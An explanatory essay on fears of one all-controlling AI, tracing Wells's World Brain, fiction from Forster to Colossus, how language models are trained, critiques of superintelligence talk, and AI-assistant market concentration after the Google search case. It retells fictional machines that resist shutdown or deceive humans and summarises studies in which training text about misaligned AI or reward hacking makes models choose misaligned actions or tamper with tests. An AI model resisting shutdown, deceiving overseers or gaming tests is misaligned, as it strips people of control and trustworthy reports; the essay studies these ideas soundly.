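# Fears of a single all-controlling AI, and the alternative of distributed human-machine symbiosis

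## What is feared and what is proposed instead

Since the 1930s people have hoped for and feared a single system that holds the world's knowledge and uses it to govern the world. Others have proposed a network in which people and machines develop together and nobody is in control. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), opens with two quotations, one expressing doubt about a single system and one expressing hope. Friedrich Hayek, writing in 1945 against central economic planning, denied that the data of a whole society could ever be given to "a single mind". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in 2025 that the AI industry is building "a brain for the world".

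Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that much useful knowledge stays with the people on the spot, who often cannot put it into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this objection because machines can now record and process a good deal of that knowledge. They expect central control to become more feasible and, in some settings, more efficient. In their view, whether that is politically harmful depends "less on centralization itself than on how power is made accountable".

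Altman's phrase sounds less like a plan for one centre when read in its original context. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) writes of "the whole industry, not just OpenAI" and expects the result to be "extremely personalized". He proposes first solving alignment, which means making sure that AI systems pursue what people really want over the long term. He then wants to spread superintelligence widely and cheaply, so that it is "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every intellectual task. Altman was still hopeful about it in July 2026, when Fortune (2026) quoted him calling the prospect "hugely positive". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for the essay but objected that it tries to reassure readers when the default outcome is clearly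 not fine.

### Three separate fears

People who worry about a brain for the world may have any of three things in mind.

One fear is an information monopoly, in which one supplier controls most of what people can find out. This could happen without a tyrant or an especially clever machine if most people put their questions to the same AI assistant (a language model that answers questions and carries out tasks) and the company behind it decides what the assistant will tell them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe large AI systems as gatekeepers of public discourse because they increasingly shape how people search, what summaries they read and which content reaches them.

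Another fear is that a few people will rule through AI that does exactly what they want. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe one ordinary way this could happen. Large firms use their wealth to lobby and to influence what politicians discuss, and a firm that also carries the public's information has another way to exert influence. They cite research from 2014 in which US policy followed the wishes of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. That research predates today's AI, so it supports the link between wealth and influence but doesn't show how much AI adds.

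The last fear is rule by an AI itself, one that pursues its own aims and that nobody can correct any longer. Altman voiced a version of this fear in a 2016 interview, quoted in *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* (Torres, 2026), when he called a merger of humans and machines the best scenario because otherwise "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". Discussions of this fear often use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word "singleton", which means a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A superintelligence could be a singleton, but so could a dictatorship that owns one, or an elected world government.

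Each of these can happen without the others. A company could answer nine in ten of people's questions without governing anyone. A junta could run its police with AI while foreign newspapers still circulate. An AI that escaped its owners' control would take power from the same few people who were feared as rulers. Evidence for one danger is therefore weak evidence for another. A survey of how many people use ChatGPT, for example, is relevant to information monopoly but barely relevant to whether a machine could seize a state. The remedies also differ. Aligning an AI perfectly with its owner's wishes would remove the danger of disobedience but leave a would-be dictator better equipped. Ten competing suppliers would end an information monopoly, but competition would offer little protection if none of them could control the systems they built.

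People treat these fears as one partly because each feared outcome makes another more likely. Whoever controls most of the information in a country is well placed to rule it, and rulers who hand more and more decisions to a machine may be unable to take them back.

### Wells's World Brain

The hope is older than the computer. Heylighen's history of such ideas, *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, quotes the Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet, who in 1935 imagined machinery that would record everything in the universe as it happened and let anyone read any part of it from an armchair. The English novelist H. G. Wells gave the idea its best-known form in lectures and essays from 1936 and 1937, which he collected as a book in 1938.

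In *World Brain*, Wells (1938) proposed a permanent World Encyclopaedia to bring scattered knowledge together. He told the Royal Institution in London in November 1936 that the statesmen who drew up the peace of 1919 had used very little of what people then understood about politics and economics, knowledge that existed in fragments nobody had assembled. The encyclopaedia would consist of extracts and statements approved by leading authorities in each subject, and a permanent editorial staff would continually revise it as universities and research institutes sent in new work. Ordinary citizens would read it at home or in a library, in a set of volumes that Wells a year later put at twenty to forty, and school textbooks would be drawn from it. An index of all recorded knowledge and a store of microfilm would supplement the volumes and make the whole human memory "accessible to every individual".

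Wells meant the encyclopaedia to have authority. He hoped it would hold people's minds together in "something like a common interpretation of reality", and he thought world peace depended on that. But he wrote in the preface that "We do not want dictators", and in his American lecture of 1937 he listed "an improvised knowledge dictatorship" among the disastrous ways of carrying out the plan. He didn't want scientists to govern either, since a "professor-ridden world" might turn out as badly as one run by theologians. Yet in the same lectures he described the encyclopaedia as "in effect a world monopoly", as "a system of mental control about the globe", and as an intellectual authority strong enough to "control and direct our collective life".

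Later readers have focused on that second vocabulary. Rayward (1999), in *H.G. Wells's idea of a World Brain*, found in the structure of Wells's thought "notions of social repression and control that must give us pause". Wright, in *H. G. Wells’s World Brain and the Plight of the Invisible Worker*, extends this criticism to present-day AI. Wells wrote approvingly of "a common ideology" based on the encyclopaedia. Wright argues that this would leave little room for dissent, because the system would absorb differing views into one framework maintained by a small group of trained experts.

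The strength of the charge depends on what could have checked those experts. Wells would have let specialists everywhere propose amendments to the account of their own subject, and he held that an encyclopaedia for all mankind could not admit a dogma without also admitting its correction. But he wanted to leave the organisation's constitution vague at first, because he feared it would become rigid too early. He remarked that to recognise the danger of early promoters treating the organisation as their property "is half-way to averting it". So the plan relied heavily on the good faith of its editors. Nobody ever carried it out, so the dispute can only be about what Wells's words imply.

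### Four kinds of concentration

An information system can be concentrated in four ways. Ownership is concentrated when few people can sell, change or withdraw the system. Computing is concentrated when the system runs on a few machines or in a few places. Decisions are concentrated when few people make the choices about the system or about the lives of those subject to it. Content is concentrated when everyone receives the same thing.

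Wells's encyclopaedia shows that some of these can be centralised while others are not. He said in 1937 that it would "centralise mentally but perhaps not physically", and in an essay that year he proposed keeping exact copies in Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa as insurance against war. The physical store, the nearest thing the 1930s had to computing, would be spread across the world, but its content would be the same everywhere. Editorial boards would decide that content, and Wells left the question of ownership largely open.

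Because the stores hold copies of the same films, no films would be lost if a bomb destroyed the store in Peru, but a mistake or lie by the editors would reach every store at once. Altman's essay raises the same concern about ChatGPT, where a small misalignment could do a great deal of harm because hundreds of millions of people rely on it. Content can also be varied while computing is concentrated, as when rival AI developers with quite different models rent their machines from a single cloud company. The word "decentralised" is therefore unclear unless the speaker specifies which of the four meanings they intend.

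### The proposed alternative

Those who reject a single centre usually propose some form of human-machine symbiosis, a lasting partnership in which people and machines each do what the other cannot do as well. Over time, each changes the other, a process called co-evolution. Symbiosis is a looser bond than the merger Altman spoke of in 2016, because people and machines remain separate. Extended to the whole planet, the idea becomes the global brain, the network of all people, computers and the links between them, seen as one thinking system. Heylighen describes this system as having no controller, and considers the World Wide Web more robust, open and democratic than earlier centralised schemes. Rayward objected to both Wells and the global brain, arguing that a living super-organism would require ordinary people to subordinate their will and interests to it, whether or not anyone controlled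 it.

### How developers train and instruct a language model

The closest thing in use today to Wells's encyclopaedia is the language model, a program that continues a given text piece by piece. Nobody writes its knowledge entry by entry, so it is less obvious who its editors are than it was for Wells.

Developers begin with an enormous collection of books, web pages and computer code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the model's output is gibberish at first. During training, the model repeatedly receives a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability, and the software compares these probabilities with the token that really came next. The usual measure of error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model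 gave the right token. If the text is "The capital of Peru is" and the next word is "Lima", a model that gave "Lima" a probability of 0.2 has an error of about 1.61; at 0.9 the error falls to about 0.11. The software works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have made the error smaller, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction.

After training on trillions of tokens, the model predicts text very well, which has required it to absorb many facts, habits of reasoning and turns of phrase. The fact about Lima now lies in the combined effect of many weights, so nobody can open the file and read it like an entry in a book.

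A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on judgements, made by people or other models, about which of two answers is better. They also reward it for solving problems whose solutions a computer can check. Each round adjusts the weights again. Through this training, developers determine much of what users later see as the model's character, such as what it refuses to do and how it treats disputed questions. Wright draws attention to the hired workers who evaluate outputs during this training and whom the public rarely sees.

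After training, a model's weights are stored in a file, and ordinary conversations do not change them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that knowledge in this form can be stored in one central place and copied anywhere at almost no cost. Some developers publish the file, creating an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter. Others keep the file on their own servers and let people use the model only through an app or a paid connection.

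The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator (the developer, or another firm that rents the model) places ahead of everything the user types. A bank might instruct the model to discuss only accounts and loans, and to keep a formal tone. The model reads these instructions together with the customer's question each time it answers. Its training teaches it to prioritize them over most of what the customer asks, though models sometimes depart from them. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the same model can behave quite differently for two operators. An operator can rewrite the prompt in minutes for all of its users at once, and the users usually cannot see it.

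The people who choose an AI model's training text, shape its answers in later training and write its system prompt all influence what it says. When a company keeps the weights private and runs its own assistant, all these people work for that company. If it publishes the weights, ten thousand people can each own a copy, run it on their own machines and write their own system prompts. But until some of them retrain the model, they will get much the same answers to the same questions.

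## The ruling machine in fiction and its influence

E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", a famous story expressing the fear of a single ruling machine, appeared before Wells proposed his encyclopaedia. Glenn (2019), in *Best 1909 Adventures (7)*, describes it as a riposte to *When the Sleeper Wakes*, Wells's 1899 novel about a mechanised London of the future.

### Machines that nobody can leave

In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), almost everyone on earth lives alone in identical underground rooms. Buttons provide food, music and medicine, and let people see their friends remotely. The Machine gains control because people stop doing things for themselves. A Central Committee publishes a Book that tells readers which button to press for every need. Each worker knows one part of the Machine so well that nobody understands the whole, and even the Committee only announces changes it did not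 cause.

At first anyone with a permit and a respirator may visit the surface. Then the Committee abolishes respirators, and the public accepts this quietly because lecturers have found that they can compile a good lecture on the sea from earlier ones. "Beware of first-hand ideas!" one of them urges. The punishment for disobedience is Homelessness, or expulsion to the surface, which everyone expects to be fatal. When the Machine starts to fail, people complain to a committee that promises to forward their complaints, and they get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater. Eventually communications, light and air fail all over the world as the central power station in France shuts down. Forster's rebel, Kuno, says that people are still living on the surface.

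George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) has no thinking machine. The Party took power by revolution and keeps it with police and with telescreens that watch their viewers. Nobody can tell when the Thought Police are looking, so people behave as if they always are. Clerks rewrite old newspapers to match whatever the Party now claims, which leaves citizens with no evidence that life was ever different. Big Brother, the face on the posters, may not exist. Orwell combined an information monopoly with rule by a few people, but his rulers do not know everything and still have rivals. Most of the "proles", who make up some 85 per cent of the population, have no telescreen, and the Party's state and two other superstates fight an endless war that helps all three regimes survive.

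Isaac Asimov imagined gentler rulers in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), in which four Machines, one for each region of the earth, direct the world's economy. Small things have begun to go wrong, such as a steel company producing too much and a canal running two months late. Stephen Byerley, the world's Co-ordinator, suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are ignoring instructions in order to discredit the Machines, and he wants to ban the society. The robot expert Susan Calvin tells him that disobedience cannot work, because every departure from an instruction becomes data for the next one. To get 90 tonnes of steel from a manager who always produces a tenth less than instructed, a Machine will set the target at 100.

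Calvin concludes that the Machines are making the errors deliberately, to ease their opponents out of influential jobs with as little harm to each as possible. Their built-in law forbids them to let humanity come to harm, and they have worked out that humanity would suffer if anyone destroyed them. She thinks they refuse to explain because the truth might hurt people's pride. Calvin admits that all this is a guess, though one based on a lifetime with robots.

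The same story contains an example of Hayek's point about knowledge that people cannot put into words. A regional official tells Byerley that cotton buyers grade a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it, listening to it crackle and touching it with their tongues. They cannot explain what they are testing, so there is no data to give the Machine, and the buyers keep their jobs. Asimov never reconciles this with Calvin's belief that only the Machines know what is good for humanity.

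In Isaac Asimov's stories about Multivac, a giant computer, people supply the knowledge it lacks. Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013) summarises "Franchise", in which Multivac works out an election result from economic and political data, then questions one representative citizen about such things as the price of eggs, so nobody else needs to vote. Asimov's *All the Troubles of the World* extends the questioning to every adult. They report their innermost thoughts to Multivac each year, and a lie would show up because it wouldn't fit the pattern of the other answers. Multivac predicts crimes, and officials step in before they happen. In exchange, anyone can ask it for advice at a local station. An official at one of these stations reasons that peace and prosperity were too abstract a reward for giving up privacy, so people had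 to get something personal as well.

By then the government and the economy would collapse without Multivac, so nobody can switch it off. Multivac reports a plot against itself, and as the police close in on the wrong man and arrest him, the calculated danger rises from 12.3 to 22.4 per cent. The man's teenage son asks Multivac how to help, and it sends him to pull a lever that would burn out its circuits. When an official asks Multivac what it wants most, it answers that it wants to die.

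In Fredric Brown's *Answer* (1954), a story barely a page long, engineers join the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one and ask it whether there is a God. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies. When a man reaches for the switch, a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. The machine knows everything because it has absorbed every other machine, and it gains control as soon as they are connected.

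In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the United States hands its nuclear missiles to a computer that nobody can touch or turn off (Kirkus Reviews, 1967). In the 1970 film, as summarized in TCM's *The Forbin Project*, Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines prepare to fire on each other's countries, and a missile destroys a Russian town before the link is restored. The two computers then rule together. Colossus offers an end to famine and disease, calls freedom "an illusion", and predicts that people will come to defend it out of self-interest. In the sequels, outlined in Dellinger's *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (2019), a sect worships Colossus, and humanity ends up under its guardianship until people can learn to guard themselves. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus,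 the Forbin Project*, the film's subtext is that being human and idiotic, even at the risk of nuclear war, is better than surrendering our autonomy to machines.

The Borg, who first appeared in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in 1989, remove the boundary between ruler and ruled. They capture people, fit them with machinery and link their minds, so that the collective gains whatever each victim knew. Captives no longer have a separate will, so they cannot choose to leave. The link also makes the Borg vulnerable, and in a 1990 episode the crew of the *Enterprise* use their captured captain's connection to put a whole Borg ship to sleep. The writers found a leaderless enemy hard to sustain, and a 1996 film gave the Borg a queen. Global brain theorists such as Heylighen have had to answer comparisons with both the Borg and Big Brother.

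### A monopoly without a tyrant

The short film *EPIC 2014* is closer to today's AI assistants than any of these. Robin Sloan and Matt Thompson, two young journalists, released it online in November 2004 as a documentary from ten years in the future. *PEJ Writes Up EPIC* (Thompson, 2005) quotes a plot summary from an annual report on the news media. In the film, Google and Amazon merge in 2008 to form "Googlezon". Two years later, its computers take sentences and facts from every available source and recombine them into a different story for each reader. *The New York Times* sues for breach of copyright and loses. By 2014, anyone can contribute to the system, which pays people based on the popularity of their contributions. The *Times* has become a newsletter for the elite and the elderly.

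Googlezon holds data on what its users read, buy and like, and who their friends are. Nobody forces them to stay; they do so because the service suits them and its competitors have lost. Ownership is concentrated, but no two readers get the same news. The film's narrator says that for the savviest readers the result is deeper and broader than anything before it, but for too many others it is a collection of trivia, much of it untrue. Thompson told the radio programme On the Media that he and Sloan were ambivalent. The news feed he had assembled for himself already covered more topics than his local paper.

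The merger of Google and Amazon that the film predicted never happened. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to the Future with EPIC* (2014) pointed out that the two companies had become intense competitors, but credited the film with foreseeing the benefits and dangers of personalised media. Computer-written stories tailored to each reader were fantasy in 2004, but are now an ordinary request to a language model.

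### What the stories take for granted

Most of these machines have one body, one will, complete knowledge and no rival. Each assumption helps the plot. For example, a single body gives the hero something to attack, and a single will lets the villain speak as one character.

The fictional machine's traits fit real systems unevenly. Brown's engineer had a switch to reach for, but a language model is a file that can run in many data centres at once, so cutting the power to one building would not remove it. Even in some of the stories, the machine's knowledge is incomplete. Multivac's officials arrest the wrong man because a sixteen-year-old's data is in his father's file. Forster and *EPIC 2014* describe harm that comes from dependence and convenience, which does not require a single will.

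The stories by Asimov and Jones are most useful for thinking about rival machines. In Jones's story, two machines built by enemies join forces. Asimov's four Machines act as one without conspiring, because they have the same built-in law and reason in the same way. Both stories suggest that the number of machines is a poor test of whether power is divided. Ten assistants that share most of their training might give the public little more choice than one.

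Other writers have imagined many minds that remain separate. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began in 1987, thousands of highly intelligent Minds run ships and artificial worlds, argue with one another, and let people leave. When the Culture goes to war, a faction that objects breaks away. But the Minds do nearly all the work that matters, and people live in comfort largely because the Minds like having them around. In Asimov's *The Life and Times of Multivac*, which Creative Computing printed in 1976, people choose their own work, but only if it is unimportant. One of them makes a complaint that might also arise in the Culture: "We live worthlessly now."

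Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) comes nearer to symbiosis. Its human characters spend years raising digital creatures that learn slowly, as children do, and each side changes the other. The threat to the creatures is commercial, because the company that made them closes and their virtual world becomes obsolete. Outside fiction, the economist Glen Weyl has offered a rival image of superintelligence. In a talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he used the word much more broadly than usual, arguing that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system that includes people.

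### How far the stories shape public opinion

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal sorted the hopes and fears in 300 fictional and non-fictional works about intelligent machines into four pairs. People hope for long life but fear losing their humanity, and they hope for ease but fear becoming obsolete. They hope machines will gratify their desires but fear that people will no longer need each other. They also hope to dominate others with AI but fear that it will rise up against them.

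With Kate Coughlan, they then put the eight ideas to a representative sample of the British public in *Scary Robots* (2019). Only two, that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life, drew more excitement than concern. A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots, which suggests that images from films had reached them. But when asked whether they could influence how AI developed, respondents said they had no control and pointed to the power of companies and governments, or to technology's own momentum.

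A larger American survey, the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), separates these worries a little better. Pew questioned 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and found that 51 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 11 per cent were more excited than concerned. It also found that 59 per cent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. This is distrust of AI's owners, which people can feel without having seen a film about a rebellious computer.

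None of these surveys can establish that fiction caused the fear. People who already expect the worst of AI may choose darker films, and news about layoffs or surveillance could produce the same answers. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different stories and question them again months later.

Sloan and Thompson, who made the film *EPIC 2014*, informally tried two ways of presenting its future to journalists. According to their account for Poynter (2005), the journalism institute where they had worked, they first presented it as a forecast. Journalists were interested but unmoved, confident that readers would always want a credible newspaper. The pair then presented the same future as if it had already happened, and ended by asking what each news organisation would do to avoid being sidelined. Thompson recalled that audiences went from just being scared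 to thinking of solutions. Perhaps a million people eventually saw the film, including Rupert Murdoch. The account comes from the filmmakers themselves, who had no comparison group, and newspapers' later troubles suggest that any solutions had little effect.

### What founders say they took from fiction

The founders of AI companies tend to cite friendlier stories than *Colossus*. In May 2024, on the day OpenAI demonstrated a new talking version of ChatGPT, Altman posted the single word "her", the title of Spike Jonze's 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system. The operating system turns out to be talking to 8,316 other people at the same time and to be in love with 641 of them. One supplier is thus part of thousands of private lives, though Jonze treats this as a source of heartbreak and shows no attempt to take power. Elon Musk's company xAI said it modelled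 its assistant Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic series about an electronic guidebook with an answer to almost everything.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes Claude, took the title of his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* from a poem by Richard Brautigan. He ends the essay with Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, presenting the Culture as a society whose values win out over those of a brutal empire. In the essay, he also complains that people who discuss powerful AI often sound too much like science fiction, which makes others take them less seriously.

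Such remarks are weak evidence of influence, since a founder may mention a book because it shaped a decision, helps explain one already made, or supplies a good product name. The remarks do count against the idea that AI companies are acting out stories of conquest. If founders have a blind spot from their reading, it is more likely to concern benevolent machines, because Banks's readers never have to ask who owns the Minds.

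### Stories as training text

Fiction can influence AI more directly than through the people who build it, because language models learn from text that includes many stories and arguments about AI turning on people. A model trained on this text may learn that an AI in a story is likely to resist being shut down. If some of that learning carries over to the model's later role as an assistant, predictions of hostile AI could help bring it about.

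In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varying how much the training text discussed AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often in tests, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent. The later training that turns a model into an assistant weakened these differences but did not remove them.

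Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the test that checks a program. They wrote two sets of documents, one describing Claude as a habitual reward hacker and the other saying it almost never does this. Neither set demonstrated how to cheat, but a model trained on the first set cheated more. Further training, similar to what a company would use before release, removed the most blatant cheating.

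Descriptions of AI can therefore change how a model behaves, but the evidence for blaming Forster or Jones is weaker. Both teams used large batches of artificial documents, most of which described AI behavior far more bluntly than a novel does, and *Colossus* makes up a minute share of any real training collection. The models were also choosing answers in tests or cheating at small tasks, which is far less serious than taking over a missile system. The remedy looks simple, since developers can add accounts of well-behaved AI without removing any novels, although that gives the people who select the training text another way to shape everyone's assistant.

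### Whose interests the image serves

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema magazine, James O’Sullivan argues that talk of an all-powerful AI is "a strategy for power". He traces the idea from Asimov's robots and the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, through Cold War strategists, to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. O’Sullivan thinks Bostrom made a science fiction premise respectable by treating it as a subject for systematic study.

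O'Sullivan then argues that these fears benefit the executives who voice them. By warning that AI could destroy humanity, they present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build it. The possibility that a rival might build it first makes speed look like caution and public debate look like a luxury. The warnings also draw attention away from people whom AI systems already harm, such as warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates, or moderators who view images of abuse so that software can learn to filter them. His main example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour, staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that the mission of protecting humanity gave way as soon as it conflicted with money. *Abnormal Encephalization in the Age of Machine Learning*,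 an essay in e-flux, similarly complains that fear of awakening machines substitutes for confronting more fundamental political issues.

The OpenAI episode is good evidence that investors and staff could overrule a board whose job was to restrain the company. It is weaker evidence that the fear was insincere, since some of the directors who lost may have held it most strongly. O'Sullivan's examples from regulation also give his argument only mixed support. He objects that a 2023 US executive order put its strongest duties on the developers of the largest models, requiring them to share safety information with the government, yet these are the companies he thinks the fear protects from regulation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared.

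O'Sullivan worries about rule by a few people, so he wants communities to govern their own data, workers to have a say in the software that manages them, and the public or cooperatives to own some of the computing. He thinks the fear of rule by a machine distracts from this danger. But someone can hold both fears, and a company that can't be trusted with warehouse workers or elections would be a poor choice to control a superintelligence.

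A risk can be real even if it first appeared in fiction. Wells described "atomic bombs" in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), when no physicist knew how to make one. Leo Szilard read the book in 1932, thought of the nuclear chain reaction a year later, and lived to see the weapon built. But Wells's bombs went on exploding for weeks, and pilots dropped them by hand, so the novel was a poor guide to the real weapon. *Colossus* may mislead in the same way. Readers watching for a computer under a mountain that announces it has taken control might pay less attention to a popular assistant that makes no such announcement.

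## How one company could come to supply most answers

An AI assistant could become most people's source of answers through ordinary business. A supplier of knowledge tends to become dominant when its product costs a lot to create but little to copy, when its users provide data that improves it, when phone and browser makers preinstall it, and when rivals cannot get enough computing power. Most of this happened in internet search before AI assistants existed, and a US court has documented it in detail.

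### Training costs and the number of users

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company spends $1 billion training a model and $5 a year on computing to answer each user's questions. The average cost for the year would be $1,005 per user with one million users, but $6 with one billion. To break even, a newcomer with an equally good model and one million users would have to charge more than 160 times as much as a company with one billion, so few people would sign up and its cost per user would stay high.

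The advantage shrinks among companies that are already large. A rival with 500 million users spends $7 per user, a dollar more than the leader, and could make up the difference with a slightly better model. But if training the next model costs $50 billion, the leader's average cost per user rises to $55 and the rival's to $105. The number of companies the market can support therefore depends partly on whether training costs grow faster than the number of users.

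### Data from users

The operator of a search engine learns from clicks. If most people who search for "jaguar" scroll past the car and choose the animal, the operator can move the animal up. Better results attract more users, who produce more clicks and more advertising revenue, which pays for further improvement. This can leave competitors far behind. According to the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), Google trained one part of its ranking system on thirteen months of user data, an amount Microsoft would have needed more than seventeen years to collect.

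This loop seems weaker for AI assistants. Conversations improve a model only after the developer collects them, picks out the useful ones and trains the model again. Records of rejected answers and abandoned tasks help, but much of a model's ability comes from public text and from problems whose solutions a computer can check, and a company can have both before it has any users. OpenAI put its share of the US market at about 85 per cent in December 2024, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). It must have had far more conversations to learn from than anyone else, yet competitors' models have since caught up.

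### Defaults and scarce computing

A default is the product a device uses unless its owner changes the setting. Judge Amit Mehta, who tried the Google search case, found that users rarely change the default and that many don't know it exists. Phone makers can therefore sell the default position, and the company that earns the most from each user can bid the most for it.

AI developers have begun to make similar deals. Apple started building ChatGPT into its devices in December 2024 under an agreement to share revenue, and Google has distribution or marketing agreements with Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo. Perplexity, a smaller company whose assistant answers questions using web pages, persuaded Motorola to install its app on new phones, but the app does not appear on the home screen and owners cannot open it by voice.

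Computing is harder to buy than placement on a phone. Language models need specialised chips for training and for every answer. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. When chips are short, a company that ordered early can meet demand, while a rival with an equally good model has to limit use or raise prices. The largest cloud companies also rent computing to AI developers and own stakes in some of them. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by the time of the search trial, and Google has invested in Anthropic.

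### The monopoly in search

The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google in October 2020. After a ten-week trial, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies. Google handled about 89 per cent of US searches and nearly 95 per cent of those on mobile devices. Microsoft's Bing came second with 6 per cent overall.

US law allows a company to win most of a market but not to keep it by shutting out rivals. Google paid browser makers, phone makers and wireless carriers a share of its advertising revenue to be the only default search engine. These payments reached $26.3 billion in 2021, almost four times all its other search costs. About half of US searches were made through the defaults these contracts covered. Rivals received too few searches to improve and earned too little to outbid Google, so they lost the next round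 of contracts as well. Mehta found that the payments to Apple, $20 billion in 2022, also gave Apple a reason not to launch its own search engine.

One newcomer, Neeva, was founded by a former Google executive and had enough money to build its own index of the web, from which it could answer 60 per cent of searches. But it could not reach enough people, partly because the best positions for a search engine were taken, and it closed within four years of launch.

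AFP's *Google files to appeal decision in search monopoly case* (2026) quotes Google as saying that "people use Google because they want to, not because they're forced to". Judge Mehta accepted that the contracts were not the only reason for Google's dominance. But the quality of its search depended partly on user data, which the contracts helped it secure, and nobody can know how good Bing would have become with half of America's searches.

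Mehta set out the remedies in September 2025 and entered a six-year final judgment that December. Google may no longer make exclusive contracts for its search engine, its Chrome browser or its Gemini assistant. It must give qualified competitors a one-time copy of certain search index data, along with some data on how people use the engine. It must also supply them with search results and text advertisements for five years while they build their own systems. Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome, show users a screen for choosing a search engine, or stop paying for default positions.

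Generative AI had a large part in these decisions. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," Mehta wrote. No witness at the 2023 trial had described it as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing did. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that AI companies were competing fiercely with one another and had not yet replaced search. It wanted to prevent Google from extending its dominance to generative AI, so it let AI companies that plan to compete with search engines qualify for Google's data too. These companies have reason to want the data; OpenAI, for example, once asked Google for access to search results so that its models could look up current information before answering, but Google declined.

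Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and the states appealed soon afterwards. The government no longer seeks the sale of Chrome, but it wants the payments banned. Mehta had acknowledged that distributors would tend to stay with Google because it could pay more. He refused the ban because losing the money might harm browser and phone makers and their customers, and said he might reconsider if competition did not recover. The Justice Department argues that he had to decide whether competition could recover without a ban before weighing the harm to Google's partners. The states warn that without a ban Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that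 the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. The appeals court is therefore unlikely to rule before 2027.

### Users and market shares of AI assistants

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users on 29 September 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said on 28 October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. These figures are not comparable, because a person who opens an assistant once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about one weekly count out of four. OpenAI's monthly total must therefore be higher than 1.2 billion, perhaps by a lot. Many people also use both assistants, and neither count measures how much they ask.

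Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal firms scores 1,000. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms, so a market split 80–20 between two firms scores 6,800, while an even split scores 5,000. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, US regulators consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

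*Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a report by the marketing agency Momentic, gives seven leading assistants' shares of the total visits to their websites, as estimated by the traffic analysts Similarweb.

| Assistant | February 2025 (%) | Squared | October 2026 (%) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.5 | 5,852 | 56.6 | 3,204 |
| Gemini | 5.6 | 31 | 24.7 | 610 |
| Claude | 1.4 | 2 | 11.7 | 137 |
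| DeepSeek | 12.1 | 146 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Grok | 1.0 | 1 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 2.2 | 5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Copilot | 1.3 | 2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| **Index (rounded)** | | **6,040** | | **3,970** |

A score of 3,970 is equivalent to about two and a half firms of equal size. US search, where Google has 89 per cent and Bing 6, scores about 7,960. The assistants' score had dropped to about 3,840 by April 2026 and has risen slightly since. The calculation treats Gemini and Claude as wholly independent, although Google has a stake in Claude's developer. Counting them as one firm would add 578 points.

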